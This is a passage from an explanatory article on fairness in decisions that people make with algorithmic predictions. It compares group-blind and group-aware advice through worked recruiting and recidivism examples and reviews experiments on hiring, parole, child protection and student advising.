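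Unequal group sizes have a similar but milder effect. If only 10 of the 100 past cases are women, the pooled average mostly reflects men. A recruiter with the original beliefs (81 and 71) expects a pooled average of 72, sees about 74.4, and raises the estimate for men more than the estimate for women. The disparity falls to 8.2 with the blind prediction and to 6.8 with the aware one. The reversal still holds, but the claim that a blind prediction does not change δ is exact only when the groups are equal in size and the person is equally unsure about both.

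### Different beliefs about the gap

The next table keeps everything in the example except δ. A negative number means that men get the higher estimate.

| Believed gap δ | Disparity, blind | Disparity, aware | Risk, blind | Risk, aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6 | 109.4 | 101.9 |
| 4 (correct) | 4 | 4 | 100.4 | 100.9 |
| 0 | 0 | 2.7 | 104.4 | 101.3 |
| −2 | −2 | 2 | 109.4 | 101.9 |
| −10 | −10 | −0.7 | 149.4 | 106.3 |

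A recruiter who expects no gap between the groups faces the familiar trade-off between accuracy and disparity. The aware prediction lowers the risk from 104.4 to 101.3 but raises the disparity from 0 to 2.7. A recruiter who believes there is a real gap but obeys an instruction to ignore it faces the same trade-off. If an organisation can rely on its staff to obey that instruction, a blind prediction gives it equal treatment, as it would under automation.

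The aware prediction helps most when the decision-maker is wrong about which group leads. A recruiter who thinks that men lead by 10 points gives men 10 points more when using the blind prediction and 0.7 points more when using the aware one. With 125 past cases, the aware prediction would bring the expected disparity to zero, and with more data women would get the higher estimates, by up to 4 points. But if the recruiter thinks that men lead by only 2 points, the disparity is the same size with either prediction, and with unlimited data the aware prediction would raise it to 4 points.

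### A recruiter or judge who is right about the gap

In the second row of the table, the recruiter's belief is correct, and the blind prediction doesn't reduce the 4-point disparity because the recruiter knows what the prediction leaves out. *Paradoxes in Fair Computer-Aided Decision Making* (Morgan and Pass, 2019) proves a broader result of this kind for people whose beliefs are accurate.

Their notion of fairness for the algorithm is *fair treatment*, which requires that people with the same true outcome get the same distribution of scores regardless of group. It formalises a complaint by journalists at ProPublica, who found that 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend had received high COMPAS scores, compared with 23% of white defendants who did not reoffend. An algorithm can satisfy fair treatment without being group-blind. Their notion of fairness for the person is *rational fairness*,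 which a score satisfies if someone who sees both the score and the group can ignore the group without losing much, whatever decision the score is used for.

If a score is fair in the sense that its error rates are equal across groups, decisions based only on that score are fair in the same sense. But a judge who also sees the defendant's race may have a reason to use it. In ProPublica's data, 56% of Black defendants and 42% of white defendants reoffended within two years. Suppose a score flags 70% of future reoffenders and 30% of everyone else in both groups. Then 75% of the flagged Black defendants will reoffend, but only 63% of the flagged white defendants. A judge who detains people when their risk is above 70% will do best by detaining the flagged Black defendants and releasing the flagged white defendants, although they have the same score.

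Whether this happens depends on the judge's cutoff. With a cutoff of 50%, the judge detains everyone who is flagged and releases everyone else, regardless of race. The conflict arises only for cutoffs between 63% and 75%, or between 24% and 35%, which are the risks of the white and Black defendants who were not flagged. Rational fairness is a demanding standard because it must hold for every cutoff.

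Morgan and Pass prove that, for yes-or-no outcomes, a score can meet both standards only if the groups have nearly the same rate of the outcome, in which case a score that is the same for everybody meets them, or if the inputs identify the outcome perfectly. The result also covers scores that meet the standards approximately. If an imperfect score differs between groups by at most a factor of e^ε, and nobody can gain more than a factor of e^(ε/5) by using the group, then the two groups' rates differ by at most a factor of e^(4ε). For rates of 56% and 42%, this rules out any imperfect score that keeps the difference between groups within 7% and the possible gain within 1.4%. When there are more than two outcomes, the inputs must sort them perfectly into sets, and within each set both groups must have nearly the same mix of outcomes.

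The proof gives the decision-maker a safe action with a fixed payoff and a risky one that yields 1 for the right kind of person and 0 otherwise. With the flagged defendants, for example, detention might yield 1 for a defendant who would have reoffended, while supervised release always yields 0.69. Detaining them all would then lose the judge about 9% of the achievable payoff in the white cases, and releasing them all would lose about 8% in the Black cases. Choosing by coin toss for each defendant would keep the loss under 5% in both. The best policy that ignores the group can therefore be random, which few courts would accept.

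The disparity has a different source in each paper. The judge in this example discriminates because race helps predict risk even after the score is known, and would gain nothing from using race if equal scores meant equal risks in both groups. The recruiter who believes in a 10-point gap discriminates more than the facts warrant. An aware prediction can remove this excess, which arises only when beliefs are mistaken.

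### Certainty and prejudice

The recruiter in the main example is overconfident. With τ = 2, the recruiter is 95% sure that the gap is between about 4.5 and 15.5 points, but the true gap is 4, just outside that range. A more confident recruiter, with a smaller τ, learns less from the prediction. The aware prediction reduces the disparity only to 8 points if τ is 1, and to 9.3 if τ is 0.5. Reducing the disparity to 5 points takes 250 cases when τ is 2, 1,000 when it is 1 and 4,000 when it is 0.5.

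At τ = 0 the belief is *dogmatic*. The recruiter ignores every prediction, so the disparity is 10 whether the prediction is blind or aware, and the theorems do not apply. In the model, a person gives the same weight to a prediction whether or not it fits a stereotype, but real people may not. Rackstraw (2022), in *Bias-Motivated Updating in an Online Labor Market*, gave employers accurate information about the productivity of Black and white workers and found that their response depended on their implicit bias (automatic associations that people may not be aware of). If the people with the most distorted beliefs also learn the least from data that contradict them, an aware prediction will correct less than the formula suggests.

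The argument also fails when the recruiter is prejudiced, because prejudice is a preference, not a mistaken belief that data could correct. Suppose the recruiter knows that women lead by 4 points but prefers to hire men, and marks every woman down by 7. The disparity is then 3 points in favour of men with either prediction. Economists call this *taste-based* discrimination, and they call discrimination based on beliefs about averages *statistical* discrimination. The version of the model that Gillis and colleagues presented in 2025 covers both preferences and beliefs.

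Prejudice and mistaken belief can also cancel out. Suppose a recruiter believes that women lead by 10 points but marks them down by 10 out of dislike. When the prediction is blind, the recruiter treats women and men with the same features equally. The aware prediction cuts the believed gap to 6 while the penalty stays at 10, so women get 4 points less than men with the same features, and the risk rises from 129.4 to 141.9. The case is contrived, but it is a reason not to assume that better information always moves a person's decisions closer to the truth.

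### When the records are wrong and the person is right

In the model, a person is biased if the gap they believe in is larger than the gap in the training data. This definition makes sense only if the data are right. Suppose the recruiter correctly believes that women average 78 and men 74, but examiners marked the women in the past data 6 points too low, so the records show women at 72. The recruiter is then biased by the model's definition, because they believe women are 4 points ahead while the records show men 2 points ahead.

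The aware prediction then lowers the recruiter's estimate for women to 74, the same as for men. This removes the disparity, but the estimate for women is 4 points too low, and the risk is 108.9. With the blind prediction, the recruiter estimates 76 for women and 72 for men. Both estimates are 2 points too low, but the 4-point gap between them is correct, and the risk is 104.4.

With plenty of data and equal groups, the aware prediction is the more accurate aid if the error in the recorded gap is smaller than the error in the person's belief about it. If the person believes there is no gap, their error is exactly Δ, and the condition becomes the rule for wrongly recorded outcomes under automation. Justifying an aware prediction under assistance therefore requires comparing these two errors, and someone with good reason to distrust both the staff and the records cannot do that from the data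 alone.

### Learning from many predictions at once

Gillis and colleagues assume that the decision-maker learns only from the prediction for the case at hand, reasoning that the full set of predictions is too complex to learn from or is not available. A recruiter who reads hundreds of predictions a year could learn more, and this extra learning can change the results in either direction.

A blind prediction can reveal the gap if some input is a proxy for sex. In the earlier example with first names, the blind model predicts 77.6 for graduates with typically female names and 74.4 for the others. A recruiter who sees both predictions and knows that nine tenths of each name group are of the expected sex can divide the difference of 3.2 by 0.8, the difference in the share of women between the groups, to get the true gap of 4. This works only if names are related to scores through sex alone.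 With an input like education, which has its own effect on scores, the recruiter cannot separate that effect from the effect of sex.

Seeing many group-aware predictions helps a recruiter who thinks the gap is the same for every kind of graduate. With ten kinds and 100 past cases of each, the disparity would fall to about 4.3 instead of 6.

Someone who is sure of the gap but unsure of the average behaves differently. Suppose a recruiter is certain that women lead by 10 points and has a belief about the overall average with a variance of 4. Seeing only a woman's prediction of 78, the recruiter concludes that graduates in general are weaker than expected and lowers the estimate for her from 81 to 79. Seeing only a man's prediction of 74, the recruiter concludes that graduates in general are stronger than expected and raises the estimate for him from 71 to 73. The disparity falls to 6, although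 the recruiter's belief about the gap has not changed. If the recruiter sees both predictions together, the two inferences cancel. The average stays at 76, the recruiter decides 81 and 71, and the disparity is 10 again, so for this recruiter the reversal occurs only when the predictions arrive one at a time.

### Not knowing whether the prediction is blind

The model also assumes that the recruiter knows whether the prediction on the screen is group-aware or group-blind. Vendors don't always explain this, and a wrong guess matters more than one might expect.

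| What the prediction is | What the recruiter takes it for | Average decision, women | Average decision, men | Disparity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Blind | 81 | 71 | 10 | 109.4 |
| Blind | Aware | 77.7 | 74.3 | 3.3 | 100.6 |
| Aware | Aware | 79 | 73 | 6 | 101.9 |
| Aware | Blind | 82.3 | 69.7 | 12.7 | 119.7 |

In the last row the recruiter counts the gap twice. The prediction of 78 for a woman already accounts for her sex, and the recruiter adds 5 points for it again. The result is worse than having no prediction. A judge could make the same mistake with a COMPAS score by adjusting for a defendant's sex without knowing that the score already accounts for it.

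The second row is the most accurate of the four, but only by luck. The recruiter mistakes 76 for the women's average when it is the average for everybody, and this error offsets the exaggerated gap. For a recruiter whose belief was right, the same misreading would shrink the disparity from 4 to 1.3 and raise the risk from 100.4 to 102.2. Hiding the fact that a prediction is blind is therefore not a dependable way to reduce disparity, and it is also dishonest.

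Telling people that a prediction is blind has effects of its own. *On Human Factors in Machine Fairness* (Wömmel, 2025) reports an online hiring experiment with 1,251 Americans. Each participant saw eight short CVs that listed sex, education and month of birth, and estimated the chance that each candidate had scored in the top half on a maths and science test. Men and women had done equally well on the test. An algorithm then labelled each candidate a top or a low performer, and participants revised their estimates and decided whom to hire. They received $5 for hiring a top performer, nothing for hiring a low performer, and $2.50 for turning a candidate down.

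Participants saw one of three versions of the algorithm, and the instructions stated which. One version used every item on the CV, one left out sex, and one left out month of birth. All three also used the candidate's score on a similar test. This score was so informative that every version gave the same correct labels, and only the description of the algorithm differed.

The main analysis covers the 728 participants whose first estimates did not favour women. Those who saw the sex-blind version revised their estimates somewhat less than those who saw the full version, though the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.07). Their odds of hiring a man and rejecting a woman with the same CV were 63% higher. Leaving out month of birth had no such effect, so the participants were reacting to the removal of sex in particular.

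This only partly agrees with the disparity reversal. If participants had discounted the blind version because they thought that sex mattered, those who believed most strongly in a male advantage should have discounted it most. Wömmel found no such pattern in how far people revised their estimates, and a weak one (p = 0.09) in whom they hired. The labels also carried the same information in every version, so the difference can't come from the model's mechanism, in which the prediction carries no information about the gap. Participants seem to have trusted the algorithm less once they knew that it ignored sex.

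The 63% figure is easy to misread because it leaves out every pair in which a participant hired only the woman. Across all the decisions of the same 728 people, those with the sex-blind version hired 51.1% of the men and 48.6% of the women, a difference that chance could easily produce. About 26% of participants made hiring choices that their own final estimates could not explain, mostly in favour of women, and that share was similar whichever version they saw.

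## An experiment on gender-aware and gender-blind advice

Wömmel varied only the description of the algorithm, while Gillis and colleagues tested their model with advice whose content changes when it takes gender into account.

The test-takers' data came from an earlier study in which 207 men and 189 women answered six maths questions. In late 2022, 1,241 American adults recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, guessed what share of the questions some of these people had answered correctly. Each profile gave the test-taker's gender, age and whether they had a four-year college degree. Next to it, participants saw an average score of other test-takers, which the researchers called the assistant. Each participant saw up to 12 profiles in random order, and together they made 14,248 guesses.

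The researchers randomly assigned participants to six conditions, which differed in whose scores went into the average. The table shows the planned number of participants in each.

| The average covers test-takers with | Blind: both genders together | Aware: only the same gender as the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Any age and education | 125 | 125 |
| The same age range | 375 | 375 |
| The same age range and education | 125 | 125 |

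The profile listed gender in every condition, so participants knew it even when the advice was blind. They also learned the overall average score at the start, so the blind advice in the first row repeated a number they already had. That condition is therefore the closest to guessing without help.

Participants' pay fell in proportion to the squared error of their predictions, so their best policy was to report the score they expected. For example, someone who thinks a test-taker is equally likely to have scored 40% or 80% loses least on average by answering 60%. People in the model also try to minimise squared error.

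Gillis and colleagues registered their main test two days before the planned start. They would test whether the average rating of women minus the average rating of men was higher with aware advice than with blind advice. They also planned to test whether participants rated women below men, and whether participants rated women lower relative to men than the actual scores justified.

### The same guesses, averaged in two ways

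The participants evaluated 24 test-takers, 12 women and 12 men, whom the researchers chose so that the two groups matched in age and education. In the original study fewer women than men had degrees, so the 24 profiles included more women with degrees than a random draw would have. The March 2023 draft corrects for this by weighting each profile by how common its combination of age, education and gender was among the original test-takers. It also reports the unweighted averages.

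With the weights, participants who received gender-blind advice rated women below men on average, although the women had scored higher. The difference was close to zero with gender-aware advice. Without the weights, participants with blind advice rated men and women about equally, and participants with aware advice rated women above men.

The same guesses can produce both patterns, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 60% of men and 40% of women have degrees. Men average 62 points with a degree and 47 without, and women average 68 and 53, so a degree adds 15 points to a person's expected score and women score 6 points higher than men with the same education. The overall averages are 56 for men and 59 for women.

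Suppose also that participants know what a degree is worth but think gender makes no difference. With blind advice, they rate everyone with a degree at 65 and everyone without one at 50, so their ratings average 59 for men and 56 for women. With aware advice, they learn that men average 56 and women 59. If they move their averages halfway towards these figures, they lower every man's rating by 1.5 points and raise every woman's by 1.5.

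| Women minus men | Ratings, blind advice | Ratings, aware advice | Actual scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap in the population | −3 | 0 | +3 |
| People with the same education | 0 | +3 | +6 |

These numbers have the same signs as the experiment's results. The rows always differ by 3 points because the share of people with degrees is 20 percentage points higher among men, and a degree adds 15 points. In the real data, the women's lead was less even than in the example and came mostly from women with degrees, particularly older ones, who did better than men with degrees.

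Gillis and colleagues therefore attribute the lower ratings of women to a mistake about education and age, not to open bias. Participants did not see that these traits were associated with higher scores to a different extent for women than for men, but they did not rate women below men with similar profiles.

### Which disparity went down

Aware advice increased the decision disparity, the measure used in the model, from about zero to a clear advantage for women. But it reduced the average gap and the error in participants' view of how women and men compare. In every row of the example, the gap in ratings is 6 points too low with blind advice and 3 points too low with aware advice.

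On average, these participants understated the true gap instead of exaggerating it, so the result is not an instance of the disparity reversal. They resemble the recruiter who expects no gap and so faces the usual trade-off. A minority could still have exaggerated the gap, and the theorem might hold for them. The researchers acknowledge the mismatch and write that a fuller account would need a theory of average gaps for groups whose characteristics differ.

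The gap of about zero also partly reflects how much participants trusted the advice. In the example, participants who adopted the aware advice completely would rate women 3 points above men on average. That gap would be correct, but it is as far from zero as the 3-point deficit under blind advice. Equal average ratings under aware advice therefore depend on participants adopting it only in part.

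The registered tests all compare average ratings, so they don't test the other half of the theory, which predicts that individual guesses will have a lower squared error with aware advice. A smaller error in the gap suggests this, but averages for one gender are also noisier.

Gender-blind advice was of some use, since the weighted gap in ratings shrank as the averages accounted for age and then also for education. Participants may have overrated the value of a degree, which men held more often, and an average for people with the same education would correct that without using gender. Each condition that included education had only about 125 participants, though, so comparisons with the other conditions are rough.

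Participants could also learn about the gap by comparing predictions, which the model rules out. In the aware condition that ignored age and education, all women had one prediction and all men had another, so anyone who had seen one profile of each gender knew the difference between the two predictions. The researchers registered a comparison of each participant's first four guesses with the last four, which could detect this learning.

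### How firm the numbers are

The draft describes its experimental section as preliminary and incomplete. According to the registration, a pilot study suggested that the two largest conditions would have a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 6 percentage points, or a little over a third of one question. This implies a standard error of about 2 points for the effect of aware advice in those conditions, and about 2.5 points for the gap in ratings within one of the small conditions. A condition with 125 people could therefore fail to detect a true gap of 4 points in either direction.

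The public part of the registration does not mention the weights. This matters little for the main test, because aware advice raised women's ratings relative to men's with or without them. But the claim that aware advice *reduced* a disparity is true only of the weighted averages.

The women's actual lead is uncertain too. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, the difference in average score has a standard error of about 2.5 points for 189 women and 207 men, and about 10 points for 12 women and 12 men. Recruiting more participants to guess wouldn't reduce the second error, since they all evaluate the same 24 people. The comparison between blind and aware advice is safer, because it rests on random assignment and not on how well those 24 people happened to do. A lead among 396 volunteers on six questions is no evidence that women are better at maths in general.

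Gillis (2024) still listed the paper among works in progress a year after the September 2023 revision. In the abstract of the June 2025 talk, Gillis and colleagues state that the experiment confirms that leaving out protected characteristics can have unintended consequences for fairness. This fairly describes the weighted result, since omitting gender left better-performing women with lower average ratings, but it is a weaker claim than the theorems. No final estimates appear to be public as of late 2026.

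### Other studies of people who decide with a score

Few studies have compared the fairness of human, algorithmic and combined decisions, according to a 2026 paper on recruiting by Mesut Kaya and Toine Bogers. Even fewer have also varied whether the algorithm may use group membership. Most researchers vary whether people see a score or how it is presented.

Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together*, tested a risk score in a Colorado county's child-protection service. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For a randomly chosen half of the families, they could consult a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years. The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months. Injury-related hospital admissions were 21% lower among children whose families' scores the teams could consult, although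 the teams investigated no more families overall.

The model behind the score excluded race, and no team saw a race-aware version. Without the score, workers investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children, even after allowing for risk factors. With the score, they investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children, and the researchers could not detect any resulting increase in harm.

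This result seems to conflict with the theory of Gillis and colleagues, in which blind advice leaves a person's mistaken belief about a group unchanged. The two may be compatible, because the theory assumes that the person has already taken in all the other features of the case. A child-protection team has only minutes for each family, though workers could look up nearly all the information in the score themselves. If they had been using race as a rough substitute for a family history they had no time to read, a summary of that history would reduce the disparity even though it left race out. Grimon and Mills offer a related explanation, that the tool moved workers from automatic towards more deliberate thinking. But only about 170 of the children were Black, and Grimon and Mills advise caution about the result on disparity.

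The simulations also suggest that investigating strictly by score would have produced wider disparities for Hispanic and low-income children than the workers' decisions did. The race-blind score was therefore fairer when workers made the final decision, at least as measured by who was investigated.

The effects are smaller in criminal courts. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on judges and finds that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them. If judges give a score so little weight, adding group membership to it would correct few of their mistaken beliefs, much as aware advice barely influences an overconfident recruiter. The review does not compare aware scores with blind ones. It states that risk tools do not use race or gender, but the COMPAS score in *Loomis* did use gender.

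*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) kept the recommendations fixed and varied whether an explanation came with them. In its parole task, people without legal training decided alone, then with an AI recommendation, and also with a recommendation plus an explanation of its fairness. Every combination of sex, ethnicity and actual reoffending appeared once with advice to grant parole and once with advice to deny it. The recommendations were therefore right exactly half the time and carried no information about any group. Any improvement must have come from the explanations, so the experiment doesn't show which inputs a useful prediction should have.

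A decision-maker may also know things about a person that no prediction includes. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) studied a trial at Georgia State University in which specially trained advisers with access to a risk alert looked after 520 students. It estimates that two out of three of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on information outside the algorithm, such as a student's money troubles. The trial tested the whole advising programme and did not vary the alert's inputs. The researchers also lacked details of the risk model, so they could not examine the effect of using race in it.

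### Hiding the group from the person

Hiring studies have varied whether the evaluator, rather than the algorithm, has access to gender. *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity* (Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, 2024) studied recruitment for technology jobs. According to the summary in *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026), human evaluators who could see applicants' names scored women lower than men. The gap disappeared when the names were hidden, and also when evaluators saw the names together with an AI's scores.

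Both results fit the theory loosely. An evaluator who does not know an applicant's gender cannot add a believed gap to a blind prediction, so assistance works like automation and blindness does produce equal treatment. A score that is informative about the individual applicant gives the evaluator less reason to rely on beliefs about the group. Hiding names is easy for written applications, but a judge or a doctor usually meets the person.

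In *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*, Liu, Lee and Bai (2026) varied the content of the advice. Their participants evaluated résumés with a writing assistant whose suggested phrases either followed stereotypes about women, with words such as "supportive", or went against them by stressing competence. Evaluators had the same information about gender in both versions. Such advice is closer to persuasion than to prediction, and it would move ratings in the chosen direction whether or not the ratings had been wrong.

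Irlenbusch and colleagues randomised whether evaluators would learn applicants' gender, then asked participants whether they would apply for a job under four kinds of evaluation, ranging from a human alone to ChatGPT alone. Moving from a human to ChatGPT lowered application rates by 4.6 percentage points among women and 3.2 among men. Disclosing gender made no detectable difference to either sex's application rate. Irlenbusch and colleagues contrast this with Dargnies and colleagues' finding that workers choose algorithmic hiring more often when they know that the algorithm ignores gender. Wömmel's participants, who were doing the hiring, seemed to trust such an algorithm less.
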